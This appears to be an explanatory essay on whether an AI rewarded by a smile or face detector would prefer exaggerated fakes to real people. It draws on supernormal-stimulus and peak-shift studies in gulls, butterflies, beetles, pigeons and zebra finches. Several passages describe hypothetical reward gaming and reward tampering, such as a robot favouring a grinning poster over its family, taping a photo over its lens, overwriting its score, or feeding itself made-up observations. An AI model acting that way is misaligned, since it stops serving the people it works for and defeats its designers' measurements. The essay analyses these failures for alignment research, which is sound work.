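# Would an AI rewarded for humanlike features prefer exaggerated fakes to real people?

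## What would it mean to reward an AI for detecting humanlike features?

Some researchers have suggested that AI systems could come to value people if they were rewarded whenever they detected a human face, voice or smile. But an AI trained that way might favour objects that carry those features more strongly than any person does. Some animals respond this way to supernormal stimuli, which are artificial or exaggerated objects that draw a stronger response than the natural objects the response evolved for. Some songbirds, for example, prefer an oversized plaster egg with bold spots to their own smaller, paler ones.

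The usual way to train an AI on rewards is reinforcement learning. A program, the agent, tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring in higher numbers. Those numbers are the reward. Akalin and Loutfi (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, set out the standard formal version. The agent follows a policy, which is a rule for picking an action in each situation, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return from time $t$ onward is

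$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Each $R$ is the reward at one time step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula has no term for people, so a designer who wants the agent to care about them has to build that into $R$.

### A household robot and its camera

Suppose a household robot has wheels and arms, and its makers want it to value the family it lives with. They have no way to measure how well it does this, so they settle for something they can measure. A model gives every image from the robot's camera a score between 0 and 1 for "smiling human face", and the robot receives that score as its reward.

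The camera model is a detector, meaning a mechanism, evolved or trained, that gives a higher score the more strongly it registers certain features. These features probably include upturned mouth corners and visible teeth, but the makers trained the model on labelled photographs instead of listing features, so they may not know exactly which patterns it uses. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the makers care about. It is also a perceptual reward, meaning that it depends on what the robot senses. Whether anyone is there, and whether they are happy, affects the score only by changing the image. Feature-based value specification is the general approach of telling an agent what to value by naming the observable features of the valued thing or training the agent to respond to them.

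Robots of roughly this sort exist. In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) built a joke-telling robot that learned only from its listener's smiles and laughs. Software estimated the probability that the listener was smiling from a webcam picture, and a second classifier did the same for laughter from microphone audio. The reward for each joke was half the average smile score plus half the average laughter score, measured from the punchline onward. Twenty-four students each attended two sessions, one with the learning robot and one with a version that chose its material at random. In the first session, with twelve students in each group, the learning robot earned significantly higher scores. Over both sessions, the two versions scored about the same, apparently because first impressions persisted.

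The team treated the classifiers' confidence as a measure of how intense a smile or laugh was. Confidence and amusement are different quantities, but they presumably rise and fall together over the range of faces that students make at jokes. What happens outside that range made no difference to this robot, because it could only tell jokes, pull grimaces and play sounds. It could not put anything other than the student in front of the webcam.

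Models that can score almost anything on camera are now replacing such special-purpose classifiers. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that take in both video and text by having them rate a robot's progress on its task from 1 to 5. None did well across all the tasks. But a fairly small model that the team trained for the purpose improved a real robot's behaviour, and its results came closer to those from human-provided rewards than a leading commercial model's did. These ratings measure progress on a task rather than smiles, but such a model could become the household robot's detector with little more than a change of question.

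Bill Hibbard wanted to make machines far more intelligent than humans safe to live with. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers should then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their innate emotional values. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy the same reward. Hibbard (2003) quoted and disputed this objection in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

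Steven Byrnes studies how one might align a hypothetical AI that works like the human brain. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he suggests using ordinary machine learning to build face and speech detectors, so that the AI's social drives switch on when it is dealing with a person. He also suggests adding some reward for paying attention to people at all. Detectors have a smaller role in this design because they help trigger the reward but don't make up all of it.

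### Four conditions

An exaggerated fake is something other than a person that scores higher than real people do on a detector of human features. For an agent like the household robot to prefer one, four things must all be true.

1. The reward depends on detected features. Write $D(x)$ for the score the camera model gives to an image $x$. For the household robot, $R = D(x)$. In other designs $R$ might rise with $D(x)$ while other things count too.
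2. The detector's highest score lies away from real people. There is some image $x^*$, produced by something other than a person, with $D(x^*) > D(x)$ for every image $x$ that a real person produces.
3. The agent can find or make what scores highest. A poster or mask that produces $x^*$ is somewhere within the robot's reach, or the robot can put one together.
4. The agent's choices follow the score. With a person and the fake both available, the robot goes to whichever gives the higher $D$.

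Any of these can fail while the rest hold, and they fail for quite different reasons.

Designers can choose how much the reward depends on detected features, and small changes can matter. Akalin and Loutfi describe a chess companion for children whose designers estimated the probability that the child was in a good mood, partly from smiles and gaze. They rewarded the robot for the difference between the estimates before and after it offered support. A grinning poster would be a poor source of this reward because its score never changes, so the difference is always zero. The robot could still earn reward from the poster if it learned to look at the wall before offering support and at the poster afterward. Hibbard also suggested adding predicted measures of quality of life, such as health and wealth, which need not be measured with a camera.

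Whether a fake can outscore every real person depends on the particular detector, so we can't settle it by reasoning about rewards in general. Real smiling faces might already get the highest score. The scale might also have a maximum that real faces reach easily. If every clear smile scores 1.0, a fake can't score higher. But a fake could cause trouble even if some smiling stranger would outscore it, because it may still outscore the people who live in the house, especially when they're tired at dinner.

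The joke robot was safe in one respect, which was its limited reach. The household robot can reach more, since it can drive around, pick things up and turn them toward its camera, and houses are full of pictures of smiling people. An agent that could print images or order goods would have even more fakes to choose from.

The last condition is separate from the first, though the two sound alike. The reward is a number that shapes the robot during training, and what the robot does afterwards depends on what it learned. Suppose it learned that fetching slippers and telling jokes leads to high scores, and it never met a poster during training. It may keep fetching slippers even in a room where a poster would score higher. A robot that plans by predicting the score for each course of action and picking the highest would choose the poster, provided its predictions about posters are reasonably accurate.

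### Three failures

If the family comes home and finds the robot parked in front of a poster, the cause could be any of three failures, only one of which is a preference for exaggerated fakes.

The robot may have accepted a fake as equal to a person. The poster and a smiling family member both score 0.90, so the robot has no reason to prefer one over the other. Byrnes discusses such errors as false positives. His example is an AI that cares so much about the "welfare" of teddy bears that it spends resources on them that could have gone to humans.

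The robot may instead prefer an exaggerated fake. A poster with a wider mouth and bigger eyes than any real face scores 0.98, so the robot picks it over a real smile that scores 0.90. This is the failure that resembles the songbird sitting on the plaster egg.

Or the robot may have tampered with its sensor or with the reward itself, for instance by taping a photograph over its lens or overwriting the score in memory. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives hypothetical cases. In one, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In another, an agent whose reward depends on how many diamonds it seems to have collected feeds its reward function made-up observations of diamonds.

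The border between an exaggerated fake and a tampered sensor is a bit blurry. The same work counts virtual reality headsets as a real case of tampering with the input, because people build them partly to fool their own internal rewards, and one could say much the same of a poster. A workable test is whether the camera still registers what is in the room. A photograph over the lens prevents that, but with a poster on the wall, all the equipment still works as its makers intended and the high score comes from an object that is really there.

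*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, where an agent exploits a mistake in what gets rewarded, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Both ways of being fooled by a poster are gaming in this sense. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better reward model can in principle fix gaming, although whether it will in practice is one of the biggest open questions, according to the paper. A more accurate model might not help against tampering, and the designer may need to secure the hardware and software instead.

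Telling those two apart takes some care because the return adds up over time. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a source that scores $s$ at every step has a return of $s/(1-\gamma)$, or $100s$. Suppose the family smiles at the robot one step in ten, scoring 0.90 when they smile and 0 otherwise. Staying with them returns about 9, while an ordinary poster that always scores 0.90 returns 90 and an exaggerated one returns 98. Nearly all of the gain from leaving the family comes from the poster's constant smile, and exaggeration adds only 8 points. A robot that leaves real people for a poster has therefore not shown a preference for exaggeration. Testing for that preference would require offering the robot a steadily smiling person and an exaggerated face together, for the same length of time and at the same effort, and recording which one it goes to.

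### Why animals are evidence

Animals are relevant because natural selection also had to work through cues. A parent bird spreads its genes by feeding its own offspring, but it can't detect shared genes directly. Selection could instead produce responses to things that usually go along with offspring, such as an egg in the nest or an open, begging beak. This is feature-based value specification without a designer. Humans seem to work in a similar way. Byrnes thinks people have innate cues for recognizing other humans, including faces, ways of walking, the sounds of speech and soft touch. Animals therefore let experimenters use fakes to test detectors that have guided real choices for a very long time, which is hard to do with AI systems alone.

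The comparison has a serious limit because selection can only act on what ancestors actually met, and they never met the fakes. *Superstimuli*, a wiki entry by the pseudonymous editors brook, Multicore and Ruby, gives the example of a candy bar. It contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment where human taste evolved, so there was never any selection pressure to resist it.

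A designer can at least try to anticipate the fakes. Lee and colleagues had a related problem because their videos mostly showed robots succeeding, and a model trained only on successes has little chance to learn what failure looks like. They created 54,135 extra examples of failure by pairing videos with instructions that the robot had not carried out, or had only nearly carried out, and by cutting successful videos short so that the task was left unfinished. The makers of the household robot could similarly add examples of posters, dolls and masks to the detector's training data, each labelled "no person". It is less clear how much this would help, since they can only add the fakes they think of, and a robot rewarded for high scores may come across others.

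## What did the experiments on supernormal stimuli find?

Few of the classic animal experiments offered a real thing and an exaggerated fake side by side, as the test for the household robot would. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions, more often showed a fake alone, or showed a fake and a natural-looking model one after the other and counted the responses to each. If an animal responds to a fake shown alone, that shows only that it accepts the fake. If the fake draws more responses than the natural-looking model when the two are shown separately, the fake is the stronger stimulus. The animal would probably choose it if offered both, but nobody has observed that choice.

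### Gull chicks and a red rod

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip. Its newly hatched chicks peck at the patch, and the parent then brings up food for them. Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, and his colleague A. C. Perdeck held model heads in front of chicks, changed one feature at a time and counted the pecks. In 1950 they reported that the strongest stimulus was a long, thin red rod that had three white rings near its pointed end and looked very little like a gull.

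Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical test on this result. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the experiment with a closely related species. The 31 chicks had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. Each saw three models, one at a time in random order. In 30 seconds, the chicks pecked the rod an average of 21.7 times, a flat card head in profile 17.1 times, and a card model of the head seen from below 16.2 times. This result gives little support to Tinbergen and Perdeck's suspicion that the rod works because it looks like the parent's bill from underneath.

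The rod's lead over the plain card head was therefore about 27%, but it varied a lot between experiments. In a second experiment the rod got twice as many pecks as the head (20.9 to 10.4), and in a third the gap was small enough to be chance (22.0 to 20.1). The rod and the plain head had the same design each time, but the other models in the series changed, and in the third experiment most of them had several of the rod's features. Ross-Smith thinks that seeing so many attractive models may have made the chicks peck more at everything, including the plain head.

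These tests never gave chicks a choice between the rod and a living parent. The card head is a fair substitute for a real head, at least for very young chicks. In an earlier test, Ross-Smith found no significant overall difference between pecking at card heads and at real heads from dead gulls, although heavier, presumably older, chicks leaned toward the more realistic models. But a living parent also moves, calls and produces food.

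The chicks may also have taken the rod for food rather than a parent, and counting pecks can't show which. Ross-Smith cites a 1981 study by Conover and Miller, who noticed that gull chicks peeped at realistic heads but were fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. They concluded that the chicks saw the rods as food. Ross-Smith's own chicks also tended to choose food items that were red, thin or striped, and the young of this species eat reddish, segmented worms. If that explanation is right, the chicks pecked at the rod because it looked like an unusually good worm, and they never preferred a fake parent to a real one.

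### What Tinbergen's data sheets showed

The best-known correction to this work concerns a claim often found in textbooks, that Tinbergen showed chicks peck most at a red patch when offered bills with patches of various colours. Tinbergen left his original data sheets and models behind when he left Leiden University, and they eventually came to the biologist Carel ten Cate. Machteld (2013), who did a doctorate under ten Cate, tells the story and reproduces the abstracts of the two papers that resulted.

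In the original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later blamed this on having shown the red-patched model more often than any of the others, and he adjusted the figures to compensate. Over the years, his published accounts of when and how he did the experiment, and what it found, also increasingly departed from the data. In a 2009 news report that Talpa reposted in *The red spot*, John Whitfield compared the study to an anecdote that had grown with retelling.

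Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment in *Tinbergen revisited*, using replicas of the original models. When they showed red more often than the other colours, as Tinbergen had, red was again not the chicks' favourite. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the order of the others stayed the same. The extra showings had made the chicks lose interest in red. Tinbergen's hunch was therefore about right, but he had never carried out the experiment he described in later years.

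These repeats used ordinary yellow bills with different patches, so they didn't test the rod. They do show how much the order and number of presentations can matter. A chick responds less to a stimulus after seeing it repeatedly, whereas the household robot's camera model would give the same image the same score every time.

### How cues add up

A rod with no head or eyes can outdo a picture of a gull if each feature adds its own amount to the response, whatever other features are there. Ethologists call this heterogeneous summation. If a plain head gets $B$ pecks and feature $i$ adds $d_i$, then a model with $n$ of these features should get

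$$P = B + d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n$$

Ross-Smith tested this by giving card heads one feature of the rod at a time. Twenty-two chicks saw every model.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds | Gain over plain head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain card head | 10.4 | |
| Head with a bill as thin as the rod | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Head with a bill twice as long | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Head with a red bill and yellow patch | 13.9 | 3.5 |
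| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| The rod | 20.9 | 10.5 |

The four separate gains add up to 10.95 pecks, close to the rod's actual gain of 10.5. More than half of that total comes from the white stripes, which no gull in this group has on its bill.

If cues add up like this, a crude object can draw a stronger response than the real thing by being very strong on one or two of them. A missing cue reduces the response only by what that cue would have added, which may be little or nothing. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck just as much at a bill with no head attached. A smile detector that added up cues might similarly give a high score to a huge set of teeth with no eyes above it.

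The rule didn't hold when Ross-Smith tested models that had all but one of the rod's features. According to the table, a head with a long, thin, red bill and no stripes should get about four more pecks than a plain head, but it got six fewer (14.1 compared with 20.1). Ross-Smith suggests that beyond a certain number of features the chicks are already pecking nearly as much as they will. That could explain why several models scored about 20, but not why this one scored below the plain head.

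Other species may combine cues differently. Hailman (1962), in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, showed models to ten chicks of an American species for a minute each. A bill alone got 7.1 pecks and a head alone got 1.1, but a head with a bill got 19.2, more than twice the sum of the parts. A fake with a single strong cue would presumably do badly with these chicks, because the bill seems to attract many more pecks when there is a head behind it.

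### Bigger eggs

Experiments with eggs come closer to a real choice. A herring gull will often roll an egg lying just outside its nest back in, so an experimenter can put two eggs there and see which one the bird takes. A dummy of normal size is also a fairly good substitute for a real egg, since a real egg does little.

Gerard Baerends, a former student of Tinbergen's, worked on this with Rudolf Drent and others from the University of Groningen. Their project, reviewed in Ruwet's (1999) *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, gave gulls choices between pairs of artificial eggs over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, Baerends decorated about 200 dummies and took them to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. The gulls ignored flat eggs and had little interest in square ones, but they went to great lengths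 to retrieve large dummies with rounded corners. The experiments showed that the gulls had genuine preferences, but only for one dummy over another.

The university's summary adds that the gulls cared little about colour or spots, which seems too strong. When the team varied the dummies' background colour, the gulls preferred green, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red, and the least attractive colours could make them stop incubating. The gulls also preferred darker speckles, and more and smaller ones. They preferred green to brown even though brown was closer to the usual colour of their own eggs. This is a preference for an unusual colour, but not for an exaggerated version of the normal one.

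The most familiar image of a supernormal stimulus is an oystercatcher, a wading bird, trying to sit on an egg far too big for it. In 1951, Tinbergen described how oystercatchers preferred oversized eggs in tests where they could also choose a normal-sized one. Ross-Smith lists oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers among the birds that respond supernormally to eggs of particular sizes or colours.

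The pattern is more complicated than popular accounts suggest. Barrett reports in *Supernormal Stimuli* that some songbirds prefer bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots to their own. That may be true of those birds, but herring gulls ranked blue fourth out of five colours and preferred small speckles, so making every feature bolder would not have produced their favourite egg.

### Spinning butterflies and beer bottles

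Male silver-washed fritillary butterflies search for females while flying. Most females are orange with black markings. In the 1950s the German biologist Dietrich Magnus tested what the males were looking for by attaching models to a rotating arm in the field. *Butterflies as Signal Receivers* (Freeman, 1998) describes the results in detail. The males liked orange best, preferred larger models to smaller ones and ignored shape. They also preferred faster fluttering, up to the machine's limit of 40 beats a second. Magnus then built a machine that spun the models instead. The males' interest kept rising until the models were turning 50 times a second, and vanished above that speed. Magnus assumed that the males' eyes could no longer follow the flicker.

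In Barrett's version, a male is more aroused by a rotating, striped cylinder than by a live female of his own species. Freeman describes males choosing some models over others, but no test of a spinning model against a live female. In a comparison of the female's two natural colour forms, males chose the rarer, darker one only 10% of the time. Magnus also pointed out that a female's scent can trigger mating behaviour without colour. A male might well approach a spinning model first from a distance and still prefer a live female at close range.

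The males in the mating tests were wild, so they may have learned to look for orange by meeting females. But Magnus found that inexperienced butterflies of both sexes had a similar preference for orange when they visited paper flowers. As with the gull chicks and their worms, part of the apparent attraction to a fake mate could come from feeding behavior.

The jewel beetles are probably the most widely told example, but they are the weakest evidence of preference. In September 1981 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were in Dongara, Western Australia, where male beetles were flying a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* recounts that they saw males trying to mate with a 375 ml "stubby" beer bottle. They then laid four stubbies on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour,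 and six males mounted bottles in all, according to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). None left until the researchers removed it, including one that held on while ants bit its genitals.

Gwynne and Rentz suggested in *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983) that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to light reflecting off the small bumps on its surface, both of which resemble a female's wing cases. The males weren't attracted by the beer, since the bottles had long been dry and the males didn't gather at the open end, as WGBH's version of the story (2013) points out.

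In the experiment with the four bottles, the males accepted the bottles, but there was no female beside them, so the experiment didn't test whether a male would fly past a female to reach a bottle. The males' refusal to leave doesn't show that they preferred bottles either. A bottle can't end the encounter, so a male could stay on it indefinitely even if he found it no more attractive than a female, much as the robot could stay with an ordinary poster.

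### When exaggeration fails

Hailman's laughing gull chicks did not prefer the long, thin bill that appeals to herring gull chicks. They pecked at it 20.7 times a minute, compared with 26.8 for a bill of normal shape. With only nine chicks the difference wasn't significant, but there was no sign of a supernormal effect. Hailman adds that black-headed gull chicks also peck at such a bill no more than at a normal one. So a stimulus that is supernormal for one species may not be for another, even a fairly close relative.

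Even where exaggeration works, too much of it can weaken the response. Ross-Smith offered chicks red rods from 1 to 12 mm thick. Pecking rose from 13.3 at 1 mm to about 18.6 at 3 and 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm. In other tests, chicks could peck at either of two red strips placed side by side. This was one of the few real choices in the gull chick work, though both options were fakes. Ten chicks preferred a strip with three white stripes, each 3 mm wide, to a plain red one (16.3 pecks to 1.4). When other chicks chose between 3 mm and 6 mm stripes, most preferred the narrower ones, and only the keenest peckers showed no clear preference. For the butterflies, removing all the black markings from a model made no significant difference, but adding extra, coarser black made it less attractive.

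Sometimes the test object frightens the animal away. Hailman put a piece of white "food" in the bill of one model head, expecting chicks to peck at it more. It got 1.9 pecks a minute, compared with 23.3 for the same head without food, and many chicks turned away and tried to hide in a corner of the box. Black-headed gulls, which carry broken eggshells out of their nests, will also remove rings and other dummies of many sizes, but very large rings scare them. *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L* warns that the scores in such tests reflect competing tendencies, so they can't measure the removal response by itself.

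This makes some of the failures hard to interpret. When pecking drops off at 12 mm, the chick's detector may be responding less strongly to the rod. When a gull avoids a giant ring, its detector might still be responding strongly, but fear overrides the response. In the second case, an agent with the same sort of detector but no fear would have nothing to hold it back.

### How common is the effect?

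Lists of supernormal stimuli are long and varied. Ross-Smith's includes female widowbirds that favour males with artificially lengthened tails, and female least auklets that favour males with crests, though males of their species have none. These females were responding to real males with an altered feature, which is closer to ordinary mate choice than responding to a cardboard head. Moths can be drawn to artificial scents too. But because such lists are made up of successes, we can't use them to estimate what share of traits would produce the effect if all were tested.

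A better guide is *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003), which reviews how animals respond to stimuli that differ from familiar ones. As a stimulus increases in something like loudness or brightness, the response often keeps rising, and some new stimuli get a considerably stronger response than the familiar one. When the total amount of stimulation stays the same and only its arrangement changes, animals respond most to stimuli close to the familiar one, and hardly any more strongly than they do to the familiar one itself. The review treats supernormality as closely related to peak shift, an effect of learning in which animals respond most to a stimulus a little beyond the one that was rewarded.

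Faster fluttering and bigger eggs fit the first description fairly well. Faces are harder to classify, because a wider mouth on a poster shows more teeth but also changes the proportions of the face. It's therefore unclear from the review whether the poster would be preferred to a normal smile.

Many experiments also don't test supernormal stimuli. In *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, small fish that live in empty snail shells chose among 3D-printed replicas. The most common pattern was for preference to keep rising up to the most exaggerated shells on offer, which were three standard deviations above the average. But shells that extreme could still occur in nature, and the researchers left more extreme ones to future studies.

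Recent experiments have given mixed results. *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* tested newly hatched chicks that could walk toward either of two displays. In the first experiment, 35 chicks went first to the larger, red object and 11 went to the smaller alternative. In the second, 24 went to the smaller objects and 16 to the large one, a difference that could be due to chance, and another 22 never left the centre. Preferring the larger of two displays also doesn't show that chicks would prefer something larger than a hen. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, the researchers predicted that barn swallows would bring more food when they heard recordings of begging cuckoo chicks, but they didn't, and the males brought less.

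## Why does a detector respond most to something it has never met?

A gull chick hatches ready to peck at red rods, and nobody can observe which stimuli shaped that response in its ancestors. Learned responses are easier to study, because the experimenter chooses the training stimuli and can then test the animal on new ones. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson published the best-known experiment of this kind.

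Hanson taught pigeons to peck for food at a disc lit by yellowish-green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm). A control group received only this training. The other pigeons also saw the disc in a yellower colour (555, 560, 570 or 590 nm, depending on the group) and got no food for pecking at it. Hanson then stopped giving food and showed all the birds a wide range of wavelengths.

The control birds pecked most at 550 nm and less at colours further from it in either direction. Birds that had learned to tell two colours apart tended to peck most at around 540 nm, which is greener than any light used in their training. This movement of the peak away from the unrewarded stimulus is called peak shift. It was weakest in the 590 nm group, whose two colours were the easiest to tell apart.

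### One curve minus another

Kenneth Spence, another psychologist, had worked out an explanation in the 1930s. Reward creates a tendency to respond, which is strongest for the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar ones. Withholding reward creates a tendency to hold back, which spreads from the unrewarded stimulus in the same way. The animal's response depends on the first tendency minus the second. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* describes the same idea in terms of the brain, where a bell-shaped patch of excitation around the rewarded colour combines with a negative one around the punished colour.

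A bell shape is a reasonable choice for the spread. Ghirlanda and Enquist found that it describes most such curves better than the exponential shape that researchers had often suggested. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1, and suppose that the tendency to hold back is half as strong as the tendency to respond. The response to a stimulus at $x$ is then

$$f(x) = e^{-x^2/2} - 0.5\,e^{-(x+1)^2/2}$$

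At the rewarded value this comes to 1 − 0.30, or 0.70. Now take a small step to the right. The first curve is flat at its top, so the step costs almost nothing there. The second curve is already falling, so the same step gets rid of some of the holding back, and the response goes up. It stops going up where the two curves fall equally fast, which happens when

$$x = 0.5\,(x+1)\,e^{-x-0.5}$$

The response peaks near $x = 0.29$ at 0.74, about 6% higher than at the rewarded value. It then falls to 0.54 at $x = 1$ and 0.13 at $x = 2$.

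The size of the shift depends on the set-up. If the unrewarded stimulus sits at −3 instead of −1, the peak moves by less than 0.02, which fits Hanson's weak result at 590 nm. If the two tendencies are equally strong, the peak moves to 0.54, and the response there is 42% higher than at the rewarded value. If there are two unrewarded stimuli, one on each side at equal distances, their effects cancel and the peak doesn't move. *When time matters* used such a two-sided design and predicted no shift for this reason. It also cites an earlier study of people that looked for a shift with this kind of design and found none.

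Spence's account doesn't predict the strength of responses well, though. In the example, the highest response is 0.74, while an animal that never met the unrewarded stimulus would reach 1.0. But Hanson's birds that had learned to tell two colours apart pecked at their favourite more than the control birds pecked at theirs. In *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, researchers trained ants on smells and fitted one curve for the rewarded smell and another for the unrewarded one. Adding the two curves only partly accounted for what the ants did.

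*Generalization of color by chickens* found that chicks showed peak shift after learning to tell colours apart, but the shift was smaller after a fine discrimination than after a coarse one, contrary to some predictions. The formula can produce either a smaller or a larger shift for the finer discrimination. Moving the unrewarded stimulus from −1 to −0.25 reduces the shift from 0.29 to 0.21 if the tendency to hold back is half as strong as the tendency to respond, but increases it from 0.54 to 0.88 if the two are equally strong. Unless someone measures those strengths separately, the account predicts the direction of the shift much better than its size.

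### Scores that never turn down

Spence's curves describe an animal that responds according to similarity. Something else happens if the detector's job is to decide which of two categories an input belongs to. Suppose that the upward turn of the mouth corners follows a bell curve centred on 0 among smiling faces and on −1 among other faces, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A standard way to score a face is the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how often such a mouth turns up in each group:

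$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{smile}}(x)}{p_{\text{other}}(x)} = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(x+1)^2}{2} = x + 0.5$$

The squared terms cancel, so the score rises in a straight line with $x$. A typical smile at $x = 0$ scores 0.5, and a mouth at $x = 5$ scores 5.5. Only about one smile in 3.5 million would be that extreme.

| Position $x$ | Spence's difference | Log-likelihood ratio | How common, compared with a typical smile |
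|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.11 | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 5.5 | 0.000004 |

The calculation is correct. A mouth at $x = 5$ is about 245 times as likely to come from the smiling group as from the other one, but it is extremely unlikely to come from either, and the ratio leaves that out. This is characteristic of a discriminative model, which scores how well an input fits one category compared with others.

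The household robot's camera model gives scores between 0 and 1, but this limit doesn't change the ranking. If both groups are equally common, the line above converts to a probability of 0.62 for the typical smile and 0.996 for the extreme one.

The two kinds of detector would give the robot quite different preferences. If its detector worked like Spence's difference, and real smiles varied as in the example, nearly four in ten real smiles would lie beyond the peak at 0.29, so the family could probably supply the robot's favourite face themselves. Peak shift alone would give the robot a mild preference for big smiles. If the detector used the log-likelihood ratio, somebody could always make a poster with a smile that the robot preferred to the biggest real one in the house, and then another with an even bigger smile that it preferred to the first.

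The straight line depends on both groups being equally spread out. If the other faces vary twice as much as the smiling ones, the squared terms no longer cancel, and the score becomes

$$\ln 2 - \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(x+1)^2}{8}$$

This peaks at $x = 1/3$ and drops to −7.3 at $x = 5$, so the detector firmly rejects the extreme mouth. The smiling faces haven't changed, but the other group now includes more unusual faces, some with mouths more extreme than a normal smile.

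Biologists have names for these patterns. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes peak shift as a directional but limited preference for unusual stimuli. *Endless forms of sexual selection* (Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) calls a response "open-ended" if it doesn't decrease anywhere in the range studied. But a response can look open-ended only because the experimenter stopped before reaching the peak.

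### Two other ways to get there

People often show the open-ended pattern. Once they work out a rule such as "category 1 is darker", they find the darkest examples easiest to classify, however little these resemble the ones they learned from. Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, tried to suppress this pattern. Their participants learned to sort patterns of nine coloured circles into two categories that differed slightly in both hue and size, and were told to attend to one of these features. In the test, one group could use its rule on every trial, while the other could use it on only half, because the remaining trials varied the feature they had not been attending to.

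The first group's responses kept rising toward the extremes, while the second group showed a peak shift. The second group's pattern also varied with whether the rule had applied on the previous trial. Lee and Livesey conclude that people learn the physical features and the rule at the same time, and fall back on similarity when the rule becomes hard to use.

Lee and Livesey also asked participants how typical each pattern was, since someone using a rule should be able to say that an extreme pattern clearly belongs to category 1 but looks nothing like the examples. A log-likelihood ratio can represent only the first judgement.

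The other route needs no second category. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist represent each stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor in the sense organs. For example, an animal with five receptors in a row might remember a rewarded light as the activations 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. One simple way to compare a new light with this memory is to multiply the two activations at each receptor and add up the results. The familiar light scores 6. Shifting the pattern one place, to 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, lowers the score to 4, but doubling the brightness of the original light raises it to 12. In this toy version, the response weakens when the light moves and strengthens when it gets brighter, which resembles the difference between the two kinds of gradient that the same researchers found in their review.

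Size may behave like intensity, but it isn't obvious why. *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* reports that rats trained with a 50 cm black panel responded more strongly to a 100 cm one. It considers the explanation that a long panel contains everything in a short one plus something extra. That would explain why the rats respond to the long panel at all, but not why they respond to it more, since the extra part had never been paired with a reward.

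### Human faces and painted beaks

Peak shift occurs with faces as well as coloured lights. In *Chickens prefer beautiful humans*, Ghirlanda, Jansson and Enquist (2002) trained chickens to peck at a picture of an average human face of one sex and to ignore the average face of the other. They then tested the birds on a series of faces, including some that exaggerated the differences between the two averages. The chickens' responses leaned toward the exaggerated version of the rewarded sex. University students who judged the same faces had very similar preferences.

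The researchers suggested that human taste in faces might come from general properties of nervous systems, without needing a special adaptation. That goes further than the experiment can support, because two quite different mechanisms can rank a short series of pictures in the same order.

The experiment also used only a few chickens, and they were pecking for food, so their choices don't show whether they liked people. But the experiment does show that peak shift occurs with human faces as it does with coloured lights, at least when the learner has a reason to tell two kinds of face apart.

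Mate choice in zebra finches is a closer example of one animal valuing another. Young males learn from their parents what a mate should look like, and tend to choose females with their mother's beak colour and avoid those with their father's. Ten Cate and Verzijden (2006), in *Sexual imprinting can induce sexual preferences for exaggerated parental traits*, tested whether this learning also produces peak shift. They used nail polish to paint the beaks of white zebra finches that were raising broods. Some of the young males grew up with an orange-beaked mother and a red-beaked father, and others with the colours reversed.

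Once the males were mature, each met eight females with painted beaks. Some beaks matched a parent's colour, and others were a purer orange or red than either parent's. The males sang more to females with their mother's colour than to those with their father's, and even more to females whose beaks exaggerated the mother's colour. An inborn liking for red or orange can't explain the result, because the mother had the redder beak for some males and the more orange beak for others.

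These males developed their preference by growing up with two parents who differed in colour, without food rewards for correct choices. This suggests that peak shift doesn't depend on laboratory training schedules. But the males chose only among living female zebra finches, so the exaggerated feature they preferred was on a real bird. The experiment didn't offer them an orange object as an alternative.

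### What selection never corrected

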